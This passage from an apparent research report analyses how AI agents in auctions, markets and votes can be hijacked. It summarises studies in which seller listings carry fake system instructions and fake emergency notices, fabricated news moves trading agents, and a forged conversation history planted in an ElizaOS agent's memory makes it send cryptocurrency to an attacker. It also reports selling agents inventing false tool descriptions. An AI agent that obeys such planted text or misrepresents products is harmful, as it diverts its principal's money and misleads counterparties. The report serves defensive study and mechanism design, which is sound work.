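Restarting the agent doesn't change the 39.5%, but it can cut the expected number of bad rounds by a factor of more than 20. It does nothing against a backdoor, and little against poisoned memory unless it also wipes the memory.

Independence between rounds is a strong assumption. In the published tests, repeated attacks succeeded quickly against some targets and almost never against others. If, for example, 1% of agents obey any injected order and the other 99% never do, the probability that a randomly chosen agent has obeyed at least once is 1% after one round and still 1% after fifty. The 39.5% figure is therefore a reasonable warning for varied attacks by a determined opponent, but probably too high for the same attack repeated fifty times.

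All this counts against mechanisms that proceed in small steps, which some researchers recommend for AI agents for other reasons. The economist Shengwu Li called a mechanism *obviously strategy-proof* if, whenever a player might depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing. A player can then see that honesty is best without working out what everyone else might do.

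The sealed-bid second-price auction fails this test. For a firm with a value of 6, the worst result of bidding 6 is a gain of zero, while the best result of bidding 10 is a gain of 6, if all rivals bid zero. An ascending auction, in which the price rises steadily and bidders drop out, passes the test. At a price of 4, the firm gains zero by dropping out and can't do worse by staying in with a plan to leave at 6. At a price of 7, staying in brings a loss or, at best, a gain of zero.

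Guo (2026) argues in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, that obvious mechanisms suit language models because the models reason poorly about distant possibilities. Guo measured how often four models failed to play the best strategy in games that needed at most two steps of foresight. The failure rates, combined with an allowance for changes in preference between prompts, ranged from 12.7% for Claude 3 Opus to 22% for Mixtral 8x22B. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones reason much better, so the argument is weaker now.

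Guo also proves a bound on how often an agent will depart from honesty in an obviously strategy-proof mechanism. The part that comes from prompts changing the agent's preferences is at most

Tσ²/δ²,

where T is the number of decision points, σ is the typical size of a change in the agent's valuation between prompts, and δ is the smallest margin by which honesty is better. If σ is a twentieth of δ, the bound is 2.5% for 10 decision points and 12.5% for 50. At 400 it reaches 100% and no longer rules anything out. The bound also requires an estimate of σ in advance. Guo acknowledges that the theorem gives no protection against prompts written by an adversary, who can make the change as large as it likes.

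In an ascending auction where the price rises by 0.2 at a time, the firm's agent makes 30 decisions before the price reaches 6. If each decision carries a 1% risk of hijacking, the agent has a 26% chance of being hijacked before then, compared with 1% for a single sealed bid. But the ascending auction limits the harm from some attacks. An order to win at any price makes no difference until the price passes 6, and a firm that is watching can withdraw its agent at that point. With a sealed bid, the firm may not learn about the order until it has bought the item. In the ascending auction, an order to drop out is more dangerous than an order to win at any price, because the agent can't come back in.

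The choice between a sealed bid and an ascending auction therefore depends on supervision. If nobody watches the agent between steps, a single sealed bid leaves it less exposed to attack. If the firm can check each step and easily restart the agent, an ascending auction gives the firm more chances to catch an attack.

### Does a changeable prompt break the VCG auction?

Guo makes a much stronger claim about the VCG auction, of which the second-price auction is the simplest case. According to the thesis, truthful reporting can't be a dominant strategy for agents whose preferences depend on their prompts. For any payment scheme with two or more agents, some assignment of prompts supposedly makes lying profitable for at least one of them.

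Guo's proof starts with an agent that prefers outcome a to outcome a′ under its actual prompt, but a′ to a under another prompt. The mechanism chooses a if the agent reports truthfully, and a′ if it reports the valuation it would have had under the other prompt. Guo then picks valuations for the other agents that make the lie profitable.

The lie is profitable only because the payment has the wrong sign. In a VCG auction, each agent pays the harm it does to the others, which is their total value without it minus their total value with it. Guo's formula reverses the two terms but still subtracts the result from the agent's utility, so it pays agents for harming others and does not describe a VCG auction. If a firm values an item at 6, its agent bids 10, and a rival bids 8, the correct rule charges the firm 8, and the firm loses 2. Guo's formula would charge it −8, so the firm would get the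 item and receive 8, for a gain of 14.

The supposed counterexample fails once the sign is corrected. Let D be the amount by which the agent prefers a to a′, and let E be the amount by which the others together prefer a′ to a. A lie that switches the outcome from a to a′ loses the agent D in value and saves it E in payments, so it is profitable only if E is greater than D. But then a′ would have the higher total value, and the mechanism would have chosen it if the agent had told the truth. So truthful reporting remains a dominant strategy for whatever preferences the agent has when it reports, even if other prompts would have given it different ones.

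Changeable prompts cause a different failure from the one Guo describes. The agent has no reason to lie about its current preferences, but those preferences may not be the firm's, or may not last until the outcome arrives. Neither changing the payment rule nor using an obviously strategy-proof mechanism can correct this. An obviously strategy-proof mechanism would only make it easier for a hijacked agent to see how to get what the outsider wants.

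### Whose preferences should count

If an agent's preferences change halfway through, someone has to decide whether the mechanism should serve the old ones or the new ones. The answer depends on what the theory uses preferences for. For Bergemann and colleagues, only the human's payoff counts as a goal. The agent's preferences matter because they predict what it will do, so the designer should plan for the new ones without trying to satisfy them. The dynamic pivot mechanism instead maximises the total value to all players, based on their current types. If an outsider plants a strong desire for the item in a bidding agent, satisfying that desire counts as a gain to society.

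An AI agent bidding in an auction represents a firm, so neither its old preferences nor its new ones should count in their own right. The agent should accept a change to its preferences if the firm authorised it and reject the change otherwise. For example, it should drop its old valuation if the firm learns partway through that a factory has burned down and the item is now worth 9 to it, but not if a stranger plants the same figure. A rule that always locked in the original preferences would stop outsiders from changing them, but it would also stop the firm from correcting its own mistakes.

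The agent usually can't be sure who wrote a message. Suppose it reads that the item is now worth 9 to the firm instead of 6, and the highest rival bid is again equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. If the agent obeys a false message or ignores a genuine one, it gets the item's value wrong by 3, which costs the firm 3²/20 = 0.45 on average. If it has to bid either 6 or 9, it should follow the message whenever the message is more likely genuine than not. But if the forger of a false message can also set the highest rival bid, obeying that message costs almost 3, and the agent should follow a message only if it is at least 87% likely to be genuine.

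The agent can also hedge. If the rival bid is random and the message is equally likely to be genuine or false, the best bid is 7.5, which cuts the expected cost of the uncertainty from 0.225 to about 0.11, or just over $110 with values in thousands of dollars. If checking with the firm costs less than that, the agent should do so through a channel that strangers can't write to.

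## Experiments on AI agents in markets under manipulation

So far, this report has treated the firm's agent as either maximising the firm's gain or serving someone else. Language models are less predictable, and a mechanism is useful for them only if they respond to incentives. Researchers have put language models into simulated games and markets to find out whether they do, and what happens when someone interferes.

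### Rules delivered as text

In *GT-HARMBENCH* (2026), Cobben, Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to turn a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, each built on one of six standard two-player games. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma because each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual limits to a mutual race. The model under test advises each side separately. Across 15 models, the two recommended choices produced the highest total payoff in 61% of cases.

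Cobben and colleagues then tested five mechanisms on six models. Each was a sentence or two added to the scenario, describing a message from the other side, a contract binding that side, a mediator's recommendation, a penalty for deviating or a payment for cooperating. Without any mechanism, the models reached the best total payoff 62% of the time. All five mechanisms raised that figure, with gains ranging from 3 percentage points for contracts to 31 for the mediator.

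The mediator's success is weaker evidence about incentives than it looks. The researchers added text saying that a respected mediator had privately recommended a particular action, and they chose the action that led to a good joint outcome. The payoffs stayed the same, so in a Prisoner's Dilemma the model would still have gained by ignoring the advice. In Myerson's theory, a mediator's recommendations work because obeying them is each player's best choice. Here the models may have followed the advice because it sounded trustworthy.

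Contracts raised the crash rate from 6% to 38% in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each most wants to go straight while the other swerves. Each model read that a binding contract committed the other side to swerving. Models often went straight, which is the best reply to a driver who will swerve, but both sides had received the same false assurance, so more games ended in a crash. Non-binding messages also raised the crash rate, to 26%.

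The models' responses also depend on how the game is presented. When they saw a Prisoner's Dilemma as a table of payoffs with no story, they reached mutual defection, the game's only equilibrium, about 91% of the time, compared with 32% in the stories. Claude Opus 4.5 reached mutual cooperation in 98% of the stories but never with the table. So a designer who gets the payments right still can't predict what an agent will do without knowing how someone will describe those payments to it.

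Delivering rules as text also creates a weakness that ordinary mechanisms don't have. In the second-price auction, software calculates the price, so nothing a bidder reads can change it. When the mechanism is a paragraph in the agent's prompt, anyone who can write to the prompt can remove the penalty or forge a recommendation from the mediator. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) also inserts its mechanisms into simulated traders' prompts as text. If a mediator's recommendation can raise cooperation by 31 points without changing any payoff, a forged one might lower it by as much.

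### Sellers who write to the buyer's agent

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft in which the agents for both customers and businesses are language models. A customer's agent can search for businesses, message them and pay them. A business's agent can answer questions and send a priced order proposal. In the restaurant version, each customer wants one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as parking. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

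The customer's gain from a purchase is

U = V × F − P.

V is the value of a fully satisfactory order, which the researchers set at twice its average price, and P is the price paid. F is 1 if the order includes every dish and amenity the customer wanted, and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose a customer needs parking and wants dishes that cost $11 on average, so V is $22. If the customer pays $10, they gain $12 if the restaurant has parking and lose $10 if it doesn't. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses. When a perfect search supplied the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare.

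Bansal and colleagues then let businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions.

| Tactic | Example |
|---|---|
| False authority | An invented Michelin listing and award nomination |
| False popularity | A claim of 50,000 satisfied customers |
| Fear | Warnings of food poisoning at nearby restaurants |
| Basic prompt injection | A fake system instruction to always choose this restaurant |
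| Strong prompt injection | A fake emergency notice that rivals are closed or under FBI investigation |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of the manipulation, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted it too, although the strong injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Injections often redirected all of their payments to the manipulator, and the small models were also particularly vulnerable to fake credentials and popularity claims. None of these models is recent, and the later injection tests on Claude Opus 5 suggest that the best current models would do better.

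The manipulators here are sellers inside the market. They profit from sales, and the market's operator could fine or expel them, so they resemble Hurwicz's cheats more than outsiders. But they act through a free-text description, while the welfare formula includes only prices, dishes and amenities. An outsider who managed to edit a listing could insert the same text, and a model that obeys a seller's text would presumably obey the outsider's too. The experiment is therefore a fair guide to how easily a listing can redirect a buyer's agent, though a poor guide to what an outsider would want, because a seller needs the customer's order, while a vandal may be satisfied if every order goes wrong.

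Sellers can also start exaggerating without an attacker. In *Toolflation* (2026), agents running on five models sold software tools to other agents, which chose tools by their descriptions alone. The sellers' prompt didn't mention rivals or honesty. Over many rounds, the sellers listed output fields that their tools didn't produce and copied the wording of the most popular competitors. A test that attributes every false description in a market to an attacker could therefore overstate the attacker's influence, because ordinary competition would have produced some of them.

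### Attackers trained on profit

A fixed list of tactics leaves out any the researchers didn't think of, so *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an attacker that learns from its own profits. GPT-5.2 plays the attacker. In each of five rounds, a search program writes three variations of each of the attacker's prompts, measures each one's profit against the target, and keeps the best four. Nobody tells the attacker what counts as an attack. The paper compares the attacker's profits before and after this search in four games against six target models, with 20 episodes for each comparison.

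In the bargaining game, two players divide 100 and each has a cost of 30, so an agreement creates a profit of 40 to share. If they don't agree, both get zero. The attacker earned about 20 to 22 before the search and between 39 and 65 after it. If the attacker earns more than 40 from an agreement, the target takes a loss it could have avoided by refusing. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 5 of the 100 every time and lost 25. GPT-5.2 lost 13.1 on average while the attacker gained 39.1. Their combined profit averaged 26 instead of 40, which implies that GPT-5.2 refused to deal in about seven of the 20 episodes and lost an average of about 20 in the others.

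The other games produced similar results. The table gives the attacker's average profit before and after the search for two of the targets.

| Game | Against GPT-5.2 | Against GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 20.3 → 39.1 | 20.5 → 65.0 |
| First-price auction | 7.6 → 16.8 | 12.2 → 29.2 |
| Buying from the target | 17.9 → 36.8 | 29.1 → 60.3 |
| Funding a shared project | 16.5 → 31.3 | 14.5 → 70.0 |

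In the auction, both bidders value the item at 30 and the winner pays its own bid, so the attacker's profit of 29.2 means it won for less than 1. In the sale, the item costs the target 40 and is worth 80 to the attacker, so the attacker's profit of 60.3 means GPT-OSS-120B sold it for about half its cost. The shared project costs 100 and is worth 70 to each player, and GPT-OSS-120B paid the full cost.

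Many of the winning messages contained lies about the rules. One said that bids were in units of $10 and that the system would reset any bid above 3 to zero. Another said that a player's profit was the total minus that player's share, which would make a small share look generous. Wang and colleagues emphasise that the attacker relied mainly on such negotiating tricks, but their examples include plain prompt injections in all four games.

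In a second-price auction, the firm's agent does best by bidding 6 whatever it believes about the other bidders, so lies about rivals give it no reason to change its bid. Lies about the rules can, because the agent has to know that it is in a second-price auction. Suppose a forged notice convinces it that the winner pays its own bid. If the highest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, a bid of b would then seem to earn (6 − b) × b/10 on average, which is highest when b is 3. The agent bids 3, and the firm's expected gain falls from 1.8 to 1.35, even though the actual auction is still incentive compatible.

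The attacker in these games is the target's opponent, with its own payoff and moves, so the games do not test outside manipulation. The training method would still work for such a test, because an outsider who profits from a trade could search for messages in the same way. Training an attacker also gives a more demanding test than telling a model to be greedy. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) compared ordinary self-interested sellers with sellers told to pursue profit harder, both running on Qwen2.5-14B. The sellers told to pursue profit harder asked more probing questions but earned 33.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for the ordinary sellers. With six dialogues per prompt, the difference may be chance, but it is a reason to check that a supposedly strategic attacker actually makes money.

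Wang and colleagues also used the worst episodes to defend the target models. Each model summarised its own mistakes as a short list of rules, and the researchers added the list to its prompt. Against the same attacker, GPT-5.2's average result in the bargaining game improved from −13.1 to 9.3. Preliminary tests suggest that most of the improved targets also resist a newly trained attacker, but some need further rounds.

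### Outsiders who can only post

In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, ask what an outside attacker with much less access could do to AI traders. This attacker can post text on public channels that a trading agent reads, but has no access to the agent, no broker and no compromised news agency.

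The main target was a simple agent running on GPT-4o-mini, which received market data and news for one of 15 US stocks and decided whether to buy, sell or hold. Over roughly 10,000 decisions, prompt injections changed the agent's decision 14% of the time and fabricated news 62% of the time. Two fake reports of about 30 words worked on all 15 stocks in every trial. A trading agent has a reason to ignore a stranger's commands, but it is supposed to act on news. Choi and colleagues found the same pattern in office software, where false information worked far more often than injected instructions.

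The agent relied on signs of credibility that anyone can fake. Removing a named source or an urgent label such as "BREAKING" could cut a report's success rate from 100% to zero, although the claim stayed the same. The agent's own plans also affected how often manipulation succeeded. A fake panel of market indicators worked 91% of the time when the agent had been about to hold, but only 12% when it had been about to buy.

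These rates overstate the attacker's control because Wang and Saxena count any change in the action or the number of shares as a success, so buying 90 shares instead of 100 counts the same as selling everything. But the changes were often large. A typical successful attack led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 in the attacker's chosen direction.

Better models gave only limited protection. GPT-4o completely resisted some of the cruder manipulations, but fabricated facts still worked on it 93% of the time, and GPT-5 was no better. One safety-trained model appeared immune when the fake items were labelled adversarial, but the success rate rose to 46% when the same items appeared unlabelled among real news. The success rate was still 74% when several agents debated the decision, but fell to 9% when the agents reported to a single trader. The false story still spread among those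 agents, but the trader usually didn't act on it.

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measured losses in money by giving agents $5,000 each and replaying a month of prices for about 100 large NASDAQ companies. An agent that chose its own tools earned 7.81% without news, 11.59% with genuine news and 5.26% when the researchers added coordinated fake stories. The fake stories cost it about $317 compared with genuine news, and it earned less than it did without news. One month is a short test for a trading strategy, so the exact figures mean little. Some of the other attacks, such as altering the agent's record of what it owns, require access that an outsider who can only post would not have.

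### False memories and diverted payments

An outsider can indirectly add to an agent's records if the agent saves what strangers write. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), first titled *AI Agents in Cryptoland*, demonstrated this on ElizaOS, a framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. The first attack was simply a reply on X asking the agent to send a small amount of ether, Ethereum's currency, to "my other account", and the agent sent real money. Marking outside text as data and telling the model not to obey it stopped this attack.

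The defense did not stop the next attack. On the chat service Discord, the attacker sent the ElizaOS agent a message that contained a forged conversation history and ended with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and saved the whole message. Its channels all share one memory, so when a user on X whom the attacker had never contacted later made an ordinary transfer request, the agent found the forged history and sent the money to the attacker.

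Patlan and colleagues then built a benchmark with 135 multi-step tasks and 564 attacks on them, and tested four models from 2024 and early 2025. The strongest, Claude Sonnet 3.7, resisted almost all prompt injections, but false memories still worked 55.1% of the time. The benchmark gives the model these memories directly, so it measures the damage they do once planted, not how often attackers manage to plant them. Instructions to be suspicious, or to ask for confirmation before a payment, protected the models much less against false memories than against prompt injections.

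Additional training worked much better. Patlan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-14B, on examples that included false memories. Of 121 attacks on simpler, single-step tasks, 103 succeeded before the training and 2 after, and the model remained as good at its normal work. However, the attacks used in training were of the same general kind as those in the test, and the researchers did not test the trained model on the longer tasks.

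Some of the attacks targeted votes instead of payments. Many blockchain projects let token holders vote on proposals, and the benchmark includes a false memory with an instruction to vote for a particular proposal before carrying out the user's request. This brings the experiment closer to mechanism design, because a vote turns many participants' messages into one outcome. But the benchmark records only whether the agent cast the vote the attacker wanted. It does not simulate the other voters, who might change their votes if they suspected tampering.

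### Losses that nobody counted

Most of these experiments measure one principal's loss, but other people can lose more. In the first-price auction, Wang and colleagues report the two bidders' profits. When the attacker persuaded GPT-OSS-120B to bid almost nothing, an item that both bidders valued at 30 sold for less than 1. Serious competition could have pushed the price close to 30, so the seller may have lost far more than the deceived bidder. In *TradeTrap*, the prices come from the past and don't react to the agents' trades, so no counterparty gains or loses.

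A full account of losses would not show whether honest participants still have good reason to follow the rules. To test that, an experimenter would have to run the same market twice with the same hijacked agent, with another participant behaving honestly in one run and breaking the rules in the other. In a second-price auction, theory already shows that a rival still does best by bidding its true value, whatever an outsider makes the hijacked agent bid. No such theorem covers markets in which agents negotiate in ordinary language, and few researchers have studied the question experimentally.

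*Magentic Marketplace* comes close to testing outside manipulation, though largely unintentionally. Bansal and colleagues found that customers' agents strongly preferred the first proposal they received. The preference was weakest for GPT-4.1 in the market for building contractors, where it accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. At those rates, a seller who makes $10 on each sale can expect $6.00 per customer if it replies first and $1.33 if it replies third, so it would pay up to $4.67 per customer to reply first instead of third before spending anything on a better offer. An outsider could exploit this preference by delaying an honest seller's messages. The seller would lose most of its sales, even though the customer's agent read nothing false and followed no outsider's instructions.

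## Equilibria that survive a limited number of hijacked players

A bidder in a second-price auction does best by bidding its true value, no matter how many of its rivals an outsider has hijacked. Most mechanisms have no such dominant strategy, but some can still guarantee that honesty remains optimal as long as the outsider controls only a few players. This guarantee holds whatever the hijacked players want or do, so it covers agents that were bribed, deceived or redirected.

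### Faulty players

Engineers have long designed computer networks that keep working when some processors fail. *Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) brought this idea into mechanism design. Up to k of the n players may be *faulty*, which means they may do anything. The designer and the sound players know k, but not who the faulty players are, how many there are or how they will behave. Eliaz mostly has mistakes in mind, but points out that a faulty player could also be malicious, or could care about something the mechanism does not offer. In one Israeli election, for example, Arab citizens preferred Ehud Barak to Ariel Sharon but stayed at home to punish Barak. An agent that obeys a stranger's order to bid 20 is faulty in the same sense, because its principal's ranking of the outcomes does not explain its bid.

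A *k-fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium* is a list of actions, one for each player, that every sound player still wants to follow whatever up to k others do. Let a\* be the list, M any set of at most k players other than i, and g the rule that turns actions into an outcome. The condition is

g(a\*ᵢ, a\* for the rest, any actions in M) ≽ᵢ g(aᵢ, a\* for the rest, the same actions in M),

for every player i, every alternative action aᵢ, every set M and everything its members might do. The symbol ≽ᵢ means "is at least as good for player i as". When k is 0, M is empty, and the condition describes an ordinary Nash equilibrium. When k is n − 1, all the other players may do anything, so every action in the list must be a dominant strategy.

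SchellingCoin, the voting scheme that pays a reward to everyone in the majority, falls between these extremes. Suppose there are 101 voters, nobody offers bribes and everyone plans to vote for the truth. If an outsider hijacks 50 voters and makes them vote for X, the other 51 still earn the full reward by voting for the truth. If the outsider hijacks 51, X wins and each of the other voters would do better to vote for X too. Truthful voting is therefore fault-tolerant up to k = 50. In the P + epsilon attack, the attacker gets around this limit by offering a bribe to all 101 voters.

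A unanimous vote for X is also fault-tolerant up to 50, so fault tolerance alone isn't enough for a designer. Eliaz therefore requires that every fault-tolerant equilibrium produce an outcome the designer wants, that every outcome the designer wants arise from some such equilibrium, and that the outcome still be one the designer wants when any k players depart from the equilibrium.

### How many faulty players a mechanism can tolerate

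Eliaz proves that a designer can meet these requirements if there are at least three players, k is less than n/2 − 1, and the rule for choosing outcomes has two properties.

*No veto power* means that if at least n − 1 players consider an outcome the best, the rule accepts it, so a single player cannot block it.

*k-monotonicity* applies when the rule accepts outcome c under one set of preferences but not under another. It requires an alternative b and a group of at least k + 1 players who all like c at least as much as b under the first preferences, at least one of whom prefers b under the second. The mechanism uses such groups to correct a false consensus. A group of k + 1 always contains a sound player, and if the consensus was right, that player has nothing to gain from overturning it. A dictatorship fails this condition for any k above zero, since an outsider who hijacked the dictator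 would control the outcome.

The faulty players and one sound player must together make up less than half of the group. The mechanism can therefore tolerate three faulty players in a group of ten, one in a group of five, and none in a group of three or four.

Eliaz illustrates the method with a prize, such as an apartment, that the designer wants to give to whoever values it most. Each contestant's first choice is to win it. Their second choice is for it to go to the person who values it most, their third is for nobody to receive it, and their last is for it to go to anyone else. With ten contestants and k = 3, everyone names a winner, and the main rules are as follows.

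- If at least seven contestants name the same person, that person wins.
- If exactly six do, that person still wins unless the other four all name the same person from outside their own group, who then wins instead.
- Otherwise the designer usually keeps the prize.

If the seven sound contestants name the right person, the three hijacked ones cannot change the result. A sound contestant who joined the three could change it, but only in favour of someone outside their group, which would be worse for that contestant. A further rule about who supported whom removes unwanted equilibria when the votes are more divided.

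The theorem assumes that the players know one another's preferences but the designer doesn't. That might be true of a committee, but not of a sealed-bid auction. The designer also can't simply choose a high k to be safe. A mechanism built for three faulty players may not work if the players know there are at most two, because a bad outcome that is unstable with three faulty players may be stable with two.

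### Wanting to comply and being no worse off

Suppose the firm values an item at 6 and its only rival values it at 2. If both bid honestly, the firm pays 2 and gains 4. An outsider then hijacks the rival's agent.

| Rival's bid | Winner | Firm's gain | Best bid for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Firm | 4 | 6 |
| 5.99 | Firm | 0.01 | 6 |
| 7 | Rival | 0 | 6 |

The firm's best bid is still 6. But with values in thousands of dollars, a hijacked bid of 5.99 cuts the firm's gain from $4,000 to $10, even though the item still goes to the right bidder. A hijacked bid of 7 sends the item to the wrong bidder. Eliaz uses a case like the last row to explain why a mechanism must protect its outcome as well as its incentives. That also protects the firm's money only if the designer counts the price as part of the outcome.

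Ittai Abraham, Danny Dolev, Rica Gonen and Joseph Halpern introduced a definition in 2006 that protects payoffs directly. A set of strategies is *t-immune* if no group of up to t players can make anyone outside the group worse off. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2008), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, write the condition, in slightly simplified notation, as

uᵢ(τ inside T, σ outside T) ≥ uᵢ(σ).

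Here σ is the recommended set of strategies, T is any group of at most t players, τ is whatever strategies they play instead, and i is any player outside T. The second-price auction isn't even 1-immune, since one hijacked rival can cost the firm almost its entire gain.

Immunity differs from *resilience*, which concerns players who collude for their own benefit. Strategies are k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players can make all its members better off by deviating. (Here k counts colluders and t counts players who may do anything, whereas Eliaz uses k for the latter.) *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) gives the example of a group of negotiators who each get 2 if they all stay at the table. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No coalition gains by leaving, so staying is k-resilient for any k. But if one of ten negotiators is hijacked and leaves,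 the payoff for each of the other nine falls from 2 to 0 if they stay. Each of them then has a reason to leave too, so staying is neither immune nor fault-tolerant.

Strategies are *(k,t)-robust* if they are t-immune and no coalition of up to k players can profit by deviating, whatever t other players do, including helping the coalition. A Nash equilibrium is the case where k = 1 and t = 0.

A stronger version of resilience requires that no member of the coalition gain. Abraham and colleagues introduced it partly for networks in which one player hijacks several machines. Suppose three bidders in a second-price auction value an item at 9, 6 and 4, and the first hijacks the second's agent and makes it bid 0. The price falls from 6 to 4, so the first bidder gains 2. The second would have lost anyway and gains nothing. Strong resilience rules this out, but ordinary resilience allows it because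 only one of the two benefits.

Halpern notes that many games have no robust equilibria. An outcome that does not depend on anyone's behaviour is immune but useless. Some researchers instead measure how much damage each malicious player can do, known as the price of malice.

### Doing without a trusted mediator

Robust equilibria are easier to find when the players have a trustworthy mediator, like the one in Myerson's theory. In a computer science problem called *Byzantine agreement*, soldiers must all follow the same order from their general, although some of them, possibly including the general, are traitors. A mediator makes this trivial, because the general tells the mediator the order and the mediator tells everyone else. But a mediator is an obvious target for an outsider. Abraham and colleagues work out when players can get the same result by talking among themselves. The table gives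 the smallest group that can do this with one rational deviator and one player who may do anything (k = t = 1).

| n must exceed | Players needed | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 3k + 3t | 7 | Private channels between players |
| 2k + 3t | 6 | Also known payoffs and a way to punish deviators |
| 2k + 2t | 5 | Private channels and a way to broadcast to everyone; approximate result |
| k + 3t | 5 | Cryptography that players cannot break; approximate result |
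| k + t | 3 | Cryptography and a trusted directory of public keys; approximate result |

An approximate result means that a rational player might gain from deviating, but only by a tiny amount that the designer can choose in advance.

The 3t in three of the rows comes from a difficulty in Byzantine agreement. Suppose an officer hears "attack" from the general, while a second officer reports hearing "retreat". The first officer can't tell whether the general sent conflicting orders or the second officer is lying. More honest witnesses would settle the question. So would a directory of public keys, because the second officer would have to produce an order signed by the general. The last row therefore needs only three players.

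Punishment reduces the multiplier on k from 3 to 2 but leaves the multiplier on t at 3, because a rational colluder fears punishment, while a hijacked agent may not. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) shows that adding options to a game can deter collusion. In its example, three pirates share 300 coins equally unless exactly two of them defect, in which case those two take 150 each. Adding a third option, to betray, makes this pact unstable, because a pirate who betrays a defecting partner takes all 300 coins. The paper proves that extra options of this kind can protect any Nash equilibrium with bounded payoffs against coalitions of any size, in the sense that some member of a profitable coalition would always do better by double-crossing the rest.

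When one pirate is hijacked and always defects, this protection gives the other two a stronger incentive to abandon cooperation. In the original game, each of them could raise its share from 100 coins to 150 by defecting too. With the new option, a pirate who expects the hijacked one to defect can get 300 by betraying it, a gain of 200 coins instead of 50.

The distinction between colluders and hijacked players also appears in the *Byzantine-altruistic-rational* model of computer networks. Byzantine participants may do anything, rational ones follow the protocol only when doing so benefits them, and altruistic ones follow it regardless. An AI agent that reliably does what its principal says would count as altruistic until someone hijacked it, and then as Byzantine.

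Even with punishment, six players cannot always replace the mediator with a conversation whose maximum length is set in advance. To see why, Abraham and colleagues consider three players who each hold part of a secret. A player earns 1 if all three state the secret correctly, 2 if that player is right and someone else is wrong, and −3 if that player is wrong. With a fixed limit, there would be a last round in which someone still had something to learn. Another player could lie in that round, still learn the secret, and sometimes earn 2 instead of 1. The players avoid this by letting chance decide when the conversation ends.

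The table also assumes that messages arrive on time. If messages can take arbitrarily long, the players cannot tell a hijacked agent that stays silent from an uncompromised one with a slow connection. According to *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (Geffner and Halpern, 2021), n must then exceed 4(k + t), so when k + t = 2, at least nine players are needed instead of seven.

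All these numbers are for the worst case, and some games need fewer players. They also apply only if the game has a robust equilibrium with a mediator. The second-price auction already has a trusted auctioneer and still isn't immune, so replacing the auctioneer with a conversation between bidders would not protect the firm's gain.

### Can language models carry out the protocol?

The theorems assume that sound players follow the protocol exactly. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether language models can reach agreement on their own. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50, and the group had 50 rounds to settle on one of the starting numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer one number to another.

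Even with no hijacked agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded 67.4% of the time, compared with 15.8% for Qwen3-8B. Success fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Warning agents in the prompt that some of them might be malicious, although none were, lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Adding between one and four malicious agents to a group of eight honest ones lowered the success rate further. The malicious agents rarely got the group to accept a wrong answer, but they often prevented any agreement, which is enough for an outsider who only wants to stop a sale or delay a verdict. This was partly because stopping required votes from two thirds of all the agents. With four malicious agents in a group of twelve, all eight honest ones had to vote to stop. Both models are small and date from 2025, so current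 agents would probably do better.

A few lines of ordinary code can remove much of this weakness. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested a similar task on groups of fifteen honest agents and several malicious ones, all running the small model Llama 3.2 3B. In theory, some method is guaranteed to reach agreement if the whole group has at least 3B + 1 members, where B is the number of malicious agents, so a group with fifteen honest agents can include up to seven malicious ones. Yet the agents often failed to reach agreement when only two or four were malicious.

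Anand and Pappas then added a filter that discards the highest and lowest proposals before each agent sees the rest. For example, suppose five honest agents propose 5, 6, 6, 7 and 7, and two hijacked ones propose 49. The average of all seven is about 18.4. Discarding the two lowest and two highest proposals leaves 6, 7 and 7, which average about 6.7. If the hijacked agents both proposed 5 instead, the filtered average would be about 5.7. Hijacked agents still have some influence, but they can't move the result outside the range of the honest proposals as long as the filter discards enough proposals from each end.

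The filter raised the agreement rate to almost 100%. It also worked when it was set to allow for more malicious agents than the group contained. With six proposals discarded from each end, every group agreed, whether it contained zero, two or four malicious agents. Without the filter, the rates were 60%, 30% and 20%. The difference is large, but each figure comes from only ten trials, and the attack was easy to filter because the malicious agents always pushed towards the extremes and didn't know about the filter.

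The same filter would fail in an auction, because extreme proposals are suspicious when agents are trying to agree on a number, but the highest bid in an auction should win. A numerical filter also can't handle arguments in ordinary language. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts the approach by having each agent judge how far to trust its neighbours' messages before using them. However, a language model makes that judgement, and a persuasive message might mislead it.

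Conversation can also increase the number of hijacked agents. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) describes an attack that is built against one known agent and changes the whole group's decision as the agents exchange messages. In one test, where a third of the agents always ran on the known agent's model, the attack spread more effectively in a group of fifteen than in a group of three.

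### One attack, many agents

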